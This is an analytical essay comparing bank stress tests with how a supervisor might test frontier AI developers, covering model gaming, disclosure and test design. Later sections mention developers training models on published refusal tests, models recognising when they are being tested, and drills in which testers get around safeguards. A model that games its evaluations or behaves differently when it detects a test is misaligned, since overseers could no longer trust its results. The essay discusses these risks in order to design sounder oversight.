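Niepmann and Stebunovs looked for similar behaviour in the European stress tests of 2014 and 2016. They could not see the banks' models, so they reconstructed them from the loss rates that the European Banking Authority published for each bank, country and type of loan. For each test, they estimated how strongly a bank's projected losses responded to growth, unemployment and inflation. They could then apply the 2016 scenario to a bank's 2014 model to estimate the losses the bank would have projected if it had not changed its model.

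The banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenario were the ones whose model changes reduced losses most. The relationship was significant at the 1 percent level, with 50 observations. Without the model changes, 2016 losses would have been higher by an average of 1.7 percent of a bank's CET1 capital. For the ten banks that benefited most, the figure was 15 percent. At 15 percent, a bank with capital of 8 against loans of 100 would lose another 1.2, which could easily turn a pass into a failure.

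The evidence has some weaknesses. The reconstructed 2014 model appears on both sides of the comparison with opposite signs, so errors in it could produce some of the relationship even if no bank had adjusted its model strategically. Selecting the ten largest gains also tends to pick banks with large errors. The banks' models predicted actual losses about as well in 2016 as in 2014, or slightly better. Both researchers worked at the Federal Reserve, which uses the rival method.

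Investors' reactions are harder to dismiss. In the two days after the 2016 results, share prices rose more at banks with larger reductions from model changes, but insurance against those banks' default also became more expensive. If investors had thought the loans were safer, the insurance should have become cheaper. They seem to have concluded that these banks could now hold less capital and pay out more to shareholders.

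### American banks and the Federal Reserve on the same scenario

In the United States, outsiders can compare the two estimates directly. In the first comparison, for the 2013 test, 18 large banks projected a combined loss of about $96 billion and the Federal Reserve projected $194 billion. *Comparing Bank and Supervisory Stress Testing Projections* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2014) found that the Federal Reserve's loan losses were higher in every category. The two differed most on mortgages and commercial property, where the banks expected little or no increase in losses from recent levels. By 2015 the totals were closer, with the banks projecting about $160 billion and the Federal Reserve $200 billion, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Are BHC and Federal Reserve Stress Test Results Converging?* (2015), but the gap in loan losses was about as wide as in 2013.

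*Fed's versus banks' own models in stress testing* (Covas, 2017), a study for a bank trade group, found the opposite. Over five years, the banks' income projections were on average more pessimistic than the Federal Reserve's. Both findings could be right, because Covas includes later years and may weight small and large banks equally. In one test, Wells Fargo projected a loss of $17.1 billion for itself, while the Federal Reserve projected a profit of $4.8 billion for the bank, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Federal Reserve much more optimistic than banks on stress-test income*.

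American banks had less to gain from optimistic estimates than European banks did, because their own estimates did not set their capital requirements. Supervisors did use those estimates to judge how well the banks managed risk. The bank analyst Gerard Cassidy told S&P that he preferred a bank to project larger losses than the Federal Reserve did. The American comparisons therefore do not establish how banks would behave if their own estimates set their capital requirements. The European tests and the Basel II studies are better evidence on that question.

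The 2026 results also show that a simple comparison can mislead. All 20 banks that published their own results projected smaller loan losses than the Federal Reserve did, according to *US banks more optimistic than Fed on loan losses*. But only nine projected a smaller fall in their capital ratio, as *DB USA undershoots Fed capital decline by 3.4pp in DFAST 2026* reports. JPMorgan Chase had the biggest gap in loan losses, and the table compares the main figures from its *2026 Annual Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Results Disclosure* (2026) with the Federal Reserve's.

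| $ billion, except the last row | JPMorgan | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Income before losses | 135.9 | 118.6 |
| Loan losses | 70.2 | 96.9 |
| of which credit cards | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| of which "other" loans | 7.2 | 22.2 |
| Charge against profit for loan losses | 95.6 | 95.0 |
| Trading and other losses | 28.7 | 22.5 |
| Profit before tax | 11.4 | −0.3 |
| Risk-weighted assets at the end | 2,089 | 1,982 |
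| Lowest CET1 ratio (%) | 12.4 | 12.6 |

JPMorgan's estimate of its loan losses is $27 billion lower than the Federal Reserve's, but its estimated charge against profit is almost the same. The charge also covers reserves for losses after the test's nine quarters, and JPMorgan would add about $25 billion to those reserves. Liberty Street Economics explained such differences in 2015: the Federal Reserve mostly counts losses when it expects them, while some banks may count them in their models only when they write off the loan. Some of the apparent optimism about loans therefore comes from when losses are counted.

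JPMorgan projected $17 billion more income than the Federal Reserve did. But it also assumed that its risk-weighted assets would grow by $107 billion, while the Federal Reserve held them nearly constant. If JPMorgan had done the same, its own capital projection would imply a final ratio of about 15.1 percent, against the Federal Reserve's 15.0. The two projections agree closely on the ratio despite large differences in income and asset growth. JPMorgan warns that it may not be able to explain the differences.

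Other banks' projections are further from the official result. Deutsche Bank's main US company projected a fall of 4.8 points in its ratio, while the Federal Reserve projected 8.2. *US banks' stress test accuracy worsens in DFAST 2024* reports that the projections of nine large banks differed from the Federal Reserve's by an average of 1.32 points in 2024. Nobody knows which projections were more accurate, because the recession in the test never happened, though the headline implies that the Federal Reserve's were correct.

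### What an official model can miss

In *Bank stress tests are too important to be left to regulators*, Gene Ludwig, who regulated national banks in the 1990s and has since advised banks, argues for firms' own tests. Banks differ in their customers and loans, he writes, and the best ones run hundreds or thousands of scenarios. A bank that passes a single government test may wrongly conclude that it is safe. He worries most about unlikely events that could destroy a particular bank, which a test written for every bank may leave out.

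The Federal Reserve's figures support part of this. In 2026 at least eight banks, including HSBC's US company and KeyCorp, have the same projected loss rate on credit cards, 17.4 percent, probably because the Federal Reserve gives small portfolios a standard rate instead of modelling them. This matters little at KeyCorp, whose projected card losses are only $0.2 billion, but the official estimate for a named bank may therefore contain little information about that bank.

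Even a detailed model can treat firms inconsistently. The Federal Reserve's *Proposed Changes to the Stress Test Modeling Framework* explains that its method for projecting regional house prices assigned steeper falls to some states than to others, which increased the projected losses of banks with many loans in those states. In *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing* (2024), Daniel Tarullo, who led the Federal Reserve's bank supervision from 2009 to 2017, identifies larger gaps in the Federal Reserve's model. He notes that it leaves out the further damage that banks' troubles would do to one another, as well as market prices that might reveal that a bank has overvalued its assets.

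Banks sometimes correct the official estimate against their own interest. In 2024 JPMorgan Chase announced that the Federal Reserve had probably overestimated one of the bank's gains and that the bank's losses under stress should be modestly higher.

But banks do not always use their knowledge when they run their own tests. According to Banking Exchange's *5 takeaways from mid size stress tests*, many mid-size banks copied the Federal Reserve's national scenario when they should have adapted it to their own region and risks. The results were not comparable, and most came with little explanation of where the bank was vulnerable. The weak tests that GAO found before 2009 suggest the same problem.

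Ludwig also fears that a government test will lead banks to measure risk in the same way, so that they all miss the same danger. This had not happened by 2015, when Deng, Hirtle and Kovner found that banks were still using their own models of loan losses. Ludwig therefore wants supervisors to require rigorous tests by each firm, whether or not the government also runs one. These would help find risks that supervisors have overlooked, but they would not justify using a bank's own estimate to set how much capital it needs.

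### Private examiners and the credit rating agencies

Hiring outsiders to make the estimate does not necessarily remove bias. The credit rating agencies were outsiders, but the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid them. US rules made a high rating more valuable by barring some regulated investors from buying lower-rated securities.

A bank could ask several rating agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the one with the most favourable answer. It also knew roughly how the agencies' models worked, and the agencies gave feedback as it put a security together. The bank could therefore adjust the mix of mortgages until the security just qualified for the top rating. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis reported that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

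Issuer payment only partly explains this failure. Companies also pay for ratings of their ordinary bonds, and those ratings were much more reliable. Thousands of companies issue bonds, so an agency loses little business by offending one, and it has decades of defaults to learn from. A few large banks supplied much of the agencies' business in mortgage securities, and many of those securities were too new to have been through a national fall in house prices.

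Auditors of frontier AI developers would be closer to the second case. Only six companies have signed the White House accord, so an auditor that lost one client might lose a large part of its income. Auditors also have few past failures to check their methods against. A public body could instead choose each developer's auditor and pay it from a levy on the industry. Congress considered a similar arrangement for rating agencies in 2010 but ordered a study instead, and regulators never adopted it.

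### What an independent estimate of AI risk would need

A supervisor of AI developers would need access to models before release, including those that only the developer's staff use. It would have to test versions with and without safeguards, because a test of the public version might measure only how well the model refuses. It would also need to see the developer's monitoring systems and records of past incidents to estimate how long the developer would take to contain misuse.

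Testers also need skill in drawing out what a model can do. A model that fails a task on a simple request may succeed with better instructions, software tools, further training or a hundred more attempts, so a failed test does not prove that the model cannot do the task. A bank's loan records, by contrast, contain the same balances whoever reads them. An inexperienced supervisor would tend to underestimate a model's danger, whereas the Federal Reserve has usually projected larger loan losses than the banks have.

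A developer knows its model best, but it may not try hard to find an ability that would delay a release. For dangerous abilities, the supervisor should therefore use the higher of its own result and the developer's, much as the supervisors of 2009 used the lower of two figures for a bank's income. The developer should also have to file its best testing methods, so that the supervisor can repeat the developer's tests and try to improve on them.

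Long tests with many attempts need a lot of computing power. The supervisor could buy its own or require developers to provide it. Running the tests on a developer's computers would be cheaper, but the developer's staff might see the questions. The supervisor would find it harder to hire staff than to get computers. More than 150 people worked on the 2009 test of 19 banks, and an AI supervisor would have to recruit from a small group of specialists whom the developers also want to hire. It would probably need to be exempt from ordinary civil service pay scales, as the Federal Reserve is, and to have limits on how soon its testers could work for a company they had tested.

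Developers would have to file the same data in the same form. A regular filing could list each model in use, how many users it has, how they reach it, who holds copies of the weights and which safeguards are active. For each incident, it could state when the misuse began, when someone with authority learned of it and when the developer contained it. Without common definitions, one developer might date an incident from the first misuse and another from when an engineer opened a report.

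### A measure as comparable as dollars

A dollar lost on a mortgage reduces a bank's capital by as much as a dollar lost on a credit card, so a supervisor can add up all the losses and compare the total with the bank's capital. Even so, the JPMorgan figures show that two parties can mean different things by a "loan loss", and losses in dollars became comparable only after accountants agreed on rules for counting them.

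No measure of AI risk has all these properties. Scores on a common test of hacking ability can rank models, but they depend on the testers' skill and do not measure how much harm would follow. An estimate of harm in dollars or lives would be closer to the loss estimate in a bank stress test, but it would depend mostly on guesses about attackers and victims.

Time to containment is more promising because it has the same unit at every company and can be measured in a drill. But an hour of misuse does more damage if the model is more capable or has more dangerous users. A supervisor also cannot add up hours across scenarios, since a quick response to hacking does not make up for a slow response to someone seeking help with a biological weapon. It would have to publish a separate result for each scenario, without combining them into a single grade.

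### Two estimates for the three developers

In the earlier invented scenario, three developers have 48 hours to contain the misuse of their models. Each developer files its own estimate before it sees the supervisor's. The supervisor bases its estimate on an unannounced weekend drill, in which its staff get around safeguards on harmless topics. The figures below are also invented.

| Hours (developer's estimate / supervisor's) | A | B | C |
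|---|---|---|---|
| To detect the misuse | 6 / 8 | 18 / 22 | 20 / 24 |
| To decide on a fix and prepare it | 2 / 10 | 4 / 10 | 4 / 10 |
| To block the misuse on every copy | 4 / 6 | 14 / 28 | 24 / 62 |
| Total | 12 / 24 | 36 / 60 | 48 / 96 |
| Shortfall against 48 hours | 0 / 0 | 0 / 12 | 0 / 48 |
| Accounts misusing the model by then | 200 / 400 | 800 / 3,200 | 1,600 / 25,600 |

All three developers pass by their own estimates, but only A passes by the supervisor's. C's own estimate is exactly at the limit, so the supervisor should ask how C arrived at it.

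The supervisor allows 10 hours for every developer's decision, based on how long these decisions took across the three drills. A could fairly object that it needs only two hours because it has senior staff on duty all night. B also objects that 10 hours is too long, and it has more at stake. But even with B's figure of four hours, the supervisor's total would be 54 hours, and B would still be six hours late. The supervisor can therefore settle the most important question about B, whether it would be on time, without deciding who is right about the 10 hours.

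C's case depends mostly on how quickly its 600 business customers install the update. C assumed that all of them would install it within a day, as their contracts require. In the drill, the last one took 62 hours. C replies that customers would act faster in a real attack than for a fault involving harmless topics, and it may be right. The supervisor could check how quickly the same customers installed urgent security updates in the past. If even one usually took more than three days, 62 hours would be too short an estimate.

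## How much of the test firms may see beforehand

In the invented drill, the supervisor did not announce the weekend beforehand. If it had, developer C could have put extra engineers on duty and asked its 600 customers to stand by for an update. C might then have met the 48-hour limit without becoming any better at handling a real attack.

Banks can also prepare for a test in ways that would not help them in a recession, and how much they can do this depends on what they know about the test. Calls for a "transparent" stress test may mean publishing the scenario, the model that turns the scenario into losses, or each bank's results. The results mainly inform outsiders, while the scenario and the model mainly inform the banks. Barr compares full disclosure of the scenario and the model to handing out exam questions in advance.

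A bank can do little with the scenario if the supervisor has already recorded its balance sheet. The Federal Reserve used to publish the scenario in February and test the loans that banks had held at the end of December. For the 2026 test, it published a draft on 24 October 2025, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), so banks had two months to adjust their loans. They could not adjust the trading positions that face the market shock, because the test used those positions as they stood a week before the draft came out.

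A bank that knows the model can use that knowledge for years. Before 2019 the Federal Reserve published only a broad description of its models. It then began to release some equations and the models' projections for invented loan portfolios, as the economists Leitner and Williams explain in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). In October 2025, with the banks' lawsuit pending, it published the models in full, and its September 2026 rule provides for public comment on major changes.

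### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

The United States had already tried a fully published stress test. In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders and guarantee mortgage securities. Congress told OFHEO to base a capital requirement for the two companies on a stress test. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of US mortgages. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reconstructs what went wrong.

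OFHEO took almost ten years to write the test, which took effect in 2002. In a paper that Fannie Mae published, Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that firms meeting the standard had "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

OFHEO tested whether each firm could keep its capital above zero through ten bad years. By law, it had to relate the mortgage losses to the worst that any sizeable region had suffered, and it chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. It assumed that house prices everywhere would move as they had in that part of the country from 1984 to 1993. Interest rates would rise sharply in one version and fall sharply in another. A statistical model estimated how many borrowers would default, using facts such as the loan's age and its size relative to the value of the house. Each firm had to hold enough capital to survive, plus 30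 percent for other risks.

On the figures they reported at the time, both firms passed in all 24 quarters. The test required so little capital that it hardly mattered. From 2003 to 2007 its requirement for Freddie Mac stayed below 2 percent, while a simple minimum in the law required between 3 and 4.5 percent. At the end of March 2008, well after house prices had started to fall, both firms still had much more capital than the test required. On 6 September the government judged them insolvent and took control. The Treasury eventually put in $187.5 billion.

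The default model was badly out of date. OFHEO had estimated it from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. In the older data, people who had borrowed more than 90 percent of a house's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed less than 60 percent. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. Even when Frame and colleagues gave the old model the actual path of house prices and interest rates, it predicted that about 0.5 percent of loans would default over two years, while the true figure at the end of 2007 was about 2 percent.

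The scenario was also mild. House prices rose by 2 percent over its first ten quarters, when new loans are at growing risk of default, and only then started to fall. They fell by 11 percent in total, compared with almost 18 percent in the actual crash.

Frame and colleagues reran the test on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the two firms' business. The table shows when the projected loss would have passed 0.45 percent of the loans, the legal minimum capital for guarantees.

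| Default model | With OFHEO's house prices | With actual prices after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
| Re-estimated, with more data on borrowers and local conditions | Second quarter of 2007 | Third quarter of 2006 |

Either updating the model or using the harsher house-price scenario would have brought the warning forward by three quarters, so the old data and the mild scenario delayed it about equally. But OFHEO could have updated the model with data available at the time, whereas nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall.

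Even the best version of the test in the table would have found little wrong before 2006. The test covered only loans the firms already held, and more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave out future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative.

### How far publication was to blame

The scenario was mild because the law based it on past regional losses and because of the region OFHEO chose, not because the test was published. Publication also does not explain why the test ignored new loans.

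Disclosure helps explain why the data were old. The 1992 law required OFHEO to publish a proposed test, consider the public's comments, and describe the test precisely enough for anyone to rerun it. OFHEO's acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box", and the agency printed every equation and parameter. To change one, it would have had to invite comments again, get clearance from other agencies and publish the whole thing again.

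That was slow but possible, and OFHEO did make technical amendments in December 2006. Frame and colleagues also blame politics. The two firms spent $172 million on lobbying from 1998 to 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, the agency's initial budget authorisation for 2005 included a condition that its director be replaced. An agency that weak might have neglected a secret model too, but it could have updated one without giving the firms a specific proposal to fight.

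Frame and colleagues suggest that publishing the model would also have allowed the firms to take risks it missed, but they do not show that this happened. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that publication made the model hard to update. Publication also allowed outsiders to check the model. Frame and colleagues could rerun the test only because OFHEO had published it, although their study came seven years too late.

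### Macro hedges and the danger of copying

Banks can tailor their holdings to a stress test without knowing the model if they can guess the scenario. Barr recalls that in the late 2010s some banks bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession much like the one in the test.

Suppose a bank pays $10 million for a contract that pays $1 billion if share prices halve within three months. The contract is cheap because investors think such a fall is very unlikely. In the market shock, prices fall all at once, so the bank's projected losses drop by $1 billion. In a real recession, the fall might take a year and a half. The contract would expire before it paid anything, and a new one would be far more expensive because investors could now see the recession coming.

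Barr says that the hedges cut projected losses by billions of dollars at some banks, which he does not name, and that supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges. This happened while most details of the models were still secret, so the episode is better evidence against making scenarios predictable than against publishing models.

A published model would let a bank identify loans whose risk the test understates. If the model assigns a 6 percent loss rate to a whole category of business loans, and a bank knows that one group of borrowers in it will lose 10 percent, the bank can lend more to that group at high interest rates without holding extra capital. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, expects banks to do this and to temporarily change their balance sheets to look safer. He notes that the Federal Reserve accepted in its proposal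 that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

Every bank would find the same loans whose risk the official model underrates. If they all bought them, they would lose money together, and the official test would not show the danger because it would contain the same mistake. Barr also fears a "model monoculture", in which banks stop investing in their own ways of measuring risk and manage themselves by the official model. Leitner and Williams think even worked examples could make banks more alike, because a bank might prefer a portfolio like one whose result it has already seen. Banks had not copied the Federal Reserve's loan models by 2015, but at that time they could not see them in full.

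### The banks' case for seeing the model

A mistake in the model costs money once the test result sets a bank's capital requirement. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, a one-percentage-point error means $5 billion of capital that it must raise or withhold from shareholders. If the model is secret, the bank can see that the official estimate differs from its own but cannot find out why. Secrecy also hurts the Federal Reserve, because the people who know the loans best cannot check its calculation. In 2009 SunTrust found mathematical errors in the supervisors' work, which it could do only because it had seen enough of that work to check it.

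Kupiec argues in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that confidentiality has also prevented outsiders from verifying how well regulators' models perform, and uses data from the 2008 crisis to show how inaccurate models could misdirect banks' resources. If the Federal Reserve's model exaggerates the losses on loans to small businesses, for example, those loans become more expensive at every large bank at once. Secrecy makes this shared error harder to find without removing it.

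Banks also have to decide on dividends, acquisitions and new lending a year or more ahead, and a bank that cannot predict its capital requirement has to hold extra capital in case the result is bad. Leitner and Williams take seriously the banks' complaint that a bank can prepare as well as possible and still fail. They cite research suggesting that uncertainty about new mortgage rules led banks to lend less. When the Federal Reserve approved its final rule in September 2026, bank lobby groups said that public participation would make the test more accurate and help banks plan their capital, as 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had made a similar point about accuracy in a February statement from the Federal Reserve (2026), saying that waiting for public feedback before recalculating banks' requirements would allow it to correct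 any deficiencies in its models.

Barr values the extra capital that the banks complain about, and he worries that they will hold less of it once they can predict the test. But supervisors who want banks to hold more capital can raise the requirement openly, as Barr proposes to do by other means. Making the test unpredictable is a poor way to set a safety margin, because cautious banks will add more capital in response than reckless ones.

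Barr's objection to relying on comments is harder to answer. Banks benefit from reporting errors that raise their requirements but have little reason to report errors that lower them, so he expects a "one-way ratchet" towards weaker tests. JPMorgan Chase's correction against its own interest in 2024 was an exception. Other people could report the errors that favour banks, but few may bother. The draft 2026 scenarios received only five comments, according to the Federal Reserve, and at least one came from a securities industry trade association (SIFMA, 2026). Disclosure also can't be undone if it goes badly, because banks will already know the models.

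### When a secret model does better

Leitner and Williams use a mathematical model to weigh gaming against excessive caution. A bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows how the risky asset would do in a crisis, but the supervisor has only an imperfect estimate. The bank always prefers the risky asset because it does not bear the full cost of getting into trouble. It passes the test if the supervisor's estimate is above a pass mark. If it fails, it must switch to the safe asset and suffers a penalty, such as a fall in its share price.

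This example, adapted from one of theirs, uses invented figures. A safe asset costs $100 and returns $100. A risky loan also costs $100 and returns $200 in normal times. There is a 50% chance of a crisis, in which a good loan returns $80, a bad one returns $20, and the bank's troubles cost everyone else $50 in either case. On average, the bank gains $40 from a good loan and $10 from a bad one. Including the cost to everyone else, society gains $15 from the good loan and loses $15 on the bad one.

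The bank can make 100 good loans and 100 bad ones. The supervisor's model passes 80 of the good loans and, by mistake, 20 of the bad ones. If the supervisor publishes the model, the bank makes exactly the loans that will pass, including 20 that it knows are bad.

If the model is secret, the bank has to consider the risk of failing. With a penalty of $50, it will try a good loan, because an 80 percent chance of gaining $40 outweighs a 20 percent chance of losing $50. It will not try a bad loan, which has only a 20 percent chance of gaining $10. With a penalty of $200, it will not try even a good loan.

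| Supervisor's policy | Penalty for failing | Good loans made | Bad loans made | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the model | Any | 80 | 20 | $900 |
| Keep it secret | $50 | 80 | 0 | $1,200 |
| Keep it secret | $200 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Keep it secret and make the test easier | $200 | 95 | 0 | $1,425 |

In the last row, the easier test would pass 95 of the good loans and 40 of the bad ones. The bank makes the good loans and still avoids all the bad ones, since it would be risking $200 to gain $10. The supervisor can use an easy test because the bank already knows which loans are bad. Leitner and Williams prove that a supervisor who can set the pass mark freely always does better with secrecy than with full publication.

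Publishing the model can be better than keeping it secret if the pass mark is fixed, or if one pass mark has to suit very different banks. Suppose one bank does not care about failing and another will not accept any chance of it. If the original test is secret, the first bank tries every loan, so society gains $900 from it, and the second makes no risky loans. If the model is published, society gains $900 from each bank. The Federal Reserve may be closer to this situation than to the table, because it applies the same model and the same minimum ratio to 32 banks.

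Partial disclosure sometimes works better than revealing the whole test or none of it, such as when banks are eager to take risks. If the supervisor revealed only which assets pass comfortably, banks would be more careful about the rest.

The mathematical model covers a single test, as Leitner and Williams acknowledge. Real banks take the test every year and see the results, so they gradually learn what scores well in the official model. Secrecy therefore probably protects less than the table suggests. It also protects little when banks misjudge their own loans, as they did with mortgages before 2008.

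### Test questions that an AI model has already seen

AI models learn from text, much of it from the internet. If a test's questions and answers are online, a model may memorize them in training and later repeat an answer without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. Researchers call this contamination. It often happens by accident, because developers collect far more text than anyone could read. A developer can also deliberately train a model on known questions, much as a bank can buy a hedge against a known scenario.

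Contamination can hurt or help the developer, depending on the test. A model that has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous skills looks more dangerous than it is, and the developer will want to point this out. On a test of safeguards, contamination makes the model look safer than it is. Suppose a supervisor publishes 500 requests for help with cyberattacks that a model ought to refuse. The developer can train its model to refuse all 500, but a criminal who words the request differently may still get help. Developers who know the test method also have an advantage, because if testers give up after 100 attempts, safeguards only have to hold that long to pass.

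A bank needs months or years to change most of its loans, while a developer can quickly retrain a model on a few hundred examples. An AI supervisor should therefore take a fixed copy of the model before revealing anything about the test, as bank supervisors do when they record the balance sheet first. The supervisor would also have to check that customers are using the same version. Some models can recognise a test while they are taking it, so hiding the questions from the developer does not guarantee that the model will behave normally.

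### What to publish and what to hold back

Keeping some test questions secret makes contamination (training a model on the test questions) less likely and easier to detect. The supervisor could write 1,000 requests that a model should refuse and publish a random half. If a model refuses 99 percent of the published requests but only 82 percent of the secret ones, it has probably learned the published ones in training. The secret half then gives the better estimate of how often the model would refuse a criminal's requests.

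To keep its questions secret, the supervisor would have to run the model on its own computers. Secrecy also brings back Kupiec's complaint, because outsiders can't tell whether the questions are good. A few independent experts, including some with no reason to want an easier test, could examine the full set if they were bound to keep it confidential.

The supervisor could publish which abilities it tests, how it scores the answers and what counts as a pass, but keep secret the exact questions and how many attempts the testers will make. A developer that failed could see the questions it had failed on and dispute them, and the supervisor would then retire those questions. This meets the banks' best argument, since a developer could get a mistake in the test corrected without seeing the whole test in advance.

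Publishing the standard but not the questions would also reduce the excessive caution in Leitner and Williams's model. A developer that does not know how much help with biology is too much might make its AI model refuse ordinary medical researchers. Their solution, an easier test, is less suitable here because when one failure could be catastrophic, a supervisor cannot safely lower the pass mark and trust developers to hold back their most dangerous models.

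Yearly renewal would guard against what happened at OFHEO, but only if the supervisor can carry it out. The law could require public comment on changes to the standard but let the supervisor replace questions without it. The old questions should stay in force until new ones replace them, because otherwise a developer that managed to delay the new ones would face no test. New questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes it difficult to tell whether safeguards have improved. To allow comparison, the supervisor could repeat a fifth of its secret questions the next year, though a sudden jump in scores on the repeated questions alone would suggest a leak.

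For the weekend drill, the supervisor would publish the 48-hour limit and the definition of containment. It would keep the date secret and have its staff get around the safeguards in a different way each time, because developers would have fixed the weakness used in the previous drill. Developer C could spend the year persuading its customers to accept automatic updates, which would also help in a real attack.

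## Publishing results firm by firm

After the weekend drill, the supervisor has a result for each of the three developers and must decide who sees it. It has three options, all of which bank supervisors have used: telling each developer only its own result, publishing a total for the industry, or publishing every result by name.

### What bank supervisors publish and what they keep back

On 24 April 2009, less than two weeks before the first results came out, US regulators still had not decided how much to disclose. Keith Hennessey, who had been President George W. Bush's chief economic adviser until that January, argued for release in *Should bank stress test results be public?* (Hennessey, 2009). He thought release had a small chance of causing a panic and a much larger chance of making markets somewhat better informed. He also thought officials tend to overestimate their control over such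 a situation, and several banks' preliminary figures did leak before publication.

The Federal Reserve went back to withholding individual banks' results in its 2011 review, according to Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015) in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*. Investors learned of its objections to some banks' capital plans only because those banks announced them. The Federal Reserve resumed publishing results for named banks in 2012, and it now gives each bank's starting capital ratio, lowest ratio under stress, projected income, and losses on each main type of loan.

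The European Banking Authority publishes much more. In 2011 it released over 3,000 figures for each bank, including holdings of each government's bonds. Analysts could therefore estimate how much each bank would lose if Greece defaulted, although the official scenario did not include a default. The European Central Bank separately tests some smaller banks and has published the fall in each one's capital ratio as a range instead of an exact figure.

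Supervisors still keep a good deal confidential. US examiners give each bank a CAMELS rating from 1 to 5, which neither they nor the bank may reveal. The European Central Bank does not publish how much extra capital it advises each bank to hold after a stress test. It also disclosed much less about its 2024 cyberattack exercise than about its tests of capital. It published general findings and gave each of the 109 banks its own results privately, presumably because criminals could use a list of the banks that recover slowly to choose targets.

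The usual argument for confidential examinations is that bankers speak more frankly to an examiner who will not repeat what they say. In the mathematical model in Mitchell Berlin's *Disclosure of stress test results* (2015), a supervisor that keeps results confidential has to be lenient with banks that admit to problems in order to get honest answers. Lenders expect this leniency and charge the banks more. A supervisor that publishes avoids the leniency but has to spend more on monitoring and demands too much capital. *The costs and benefits of bank supervisory disclosure* similarly warns that publishing routine annual examinations could make it harder for supervisors to collect information.

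An AI supervisor would face the same problem with near misses, which it may hear about only if a developer's engineers report them voluntarily. It could keep those reports confidential and still publish the results of its own drills, because drills depend much less on what engineers choose to disclose.

### What publication is supposed to achieve

The best-known argument for publication is market discipline. If investors can see that a bank is taking large risks, they charge it more for funding, and a bank that expects this has a reason to take fewer risks. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) gives the example of US savings and loan associations in the 1980s. These lenders held fixed-rate mortgages while the interest they paid depositors rose. They recorded the mortgages at their original value, so the losses appeared in their accounts only gradually.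 Reporting market values would have revealed the problem earlier and probably made it less costly for taxpayers to resolve.

Goldstein and Sapra think publication also disciplines the supervisor, and that this benefit gets too little attention. A supervisor that has promised to publish cannot quietly spare a weak bank, and outsiders can judge its methods by what later happens to the banks. Publication has this effect even if investors learn nothing new about the banks. When Allied Irish Banks needed rescuing months after it had passed the 2010 European test, everyone could see that the test had failed. If the results had been secret, the supervisors might have kept using the same method.

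This second argument matters more for AI, where the supervisor may be under political pressure to protect a favoured company. The supervisor can resist that pressure more easily if it has to publish a result for every developer on a fixed date.

### How publication can destroy insurance

Suppose two banks each need assets worth 100 to avoid a run. A supervisor finds that one has assets worth 120 and the other 90, but neither bank knows which it is. Each bank's assets will then rise or fall by 30, with equal probability. The stronger bank will end up with 150 or 90 and the weaker one with 120 or 60, so each has a 50 percent chance of a run.

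If the supervisor says nothing, investors will pay either bank 105 for its assets, because that is the average. Both banks should accept, since 105 in cash is enough to prevent a run. If the supervisor publishes its findings, investors will offer one bank 120 and the other 90. The stronger bank is still safe. The weaker one gains nothing by selling, because 90 would guarantee a run, so it keeps its assets and hopes for good luck. Publication removes the weaker bank's insurance without changing either bank's assets. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in 1971.

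In bad times, withholding all the results no longer helps banks sell their assets. Suppose three banks have assets worth 120, 80 and 40, and each tries to sell them for 100. The average value is 80, so investors who cannot tell the banks apart will not pay any of them 100. If the supervisor names only the weakest bank, the other two average 100 and both can sell at that price. If it publishes all three values, only the strongest bank can.

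The result changes again if banks already know their own condition. If a run would cost either of the first two banks a further 20, the stronger bank can expect 110 by keeping its assets (120 minus half of 20), so it will refuse an offer of 105. Without the stronger bank, the arrangement fails and neither bank is insured. Publishing both values at least lets the stronger bank sell for 120.

| Average number of runs | Publish nothing | Name only the weakest | Publish every value |
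|---|---|---|---|
| Good times, banks do not know their condition (120, 90) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad times, banks do not know their condition (120, 80, 40) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Banks know their condition (120, 90) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(With only two banks, naming the weaker one also reveals the stronger.)

The figures are invented, but the structure comes from *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner 2013), which works out the general conditions. If banks do not know their own condition, no disclosure is needed when the average bank is above the danger level, and partial disclosure is best when the average is below it. If banks do know, the average must be higher for nondisclosure to work, because strong banks will not join an arrangement that undervalues them. Full disclosure can be the only good policy when strong banks differ so much that none will accept a price based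 on a group containing weaker ones. That result also assumes the supervisor cannot assign labels at random. In the last row of the table, giving the weaker bank the stronger bank's label half the time would reduce the average number of runs to 0.25, but no supervisor could defend that in public.

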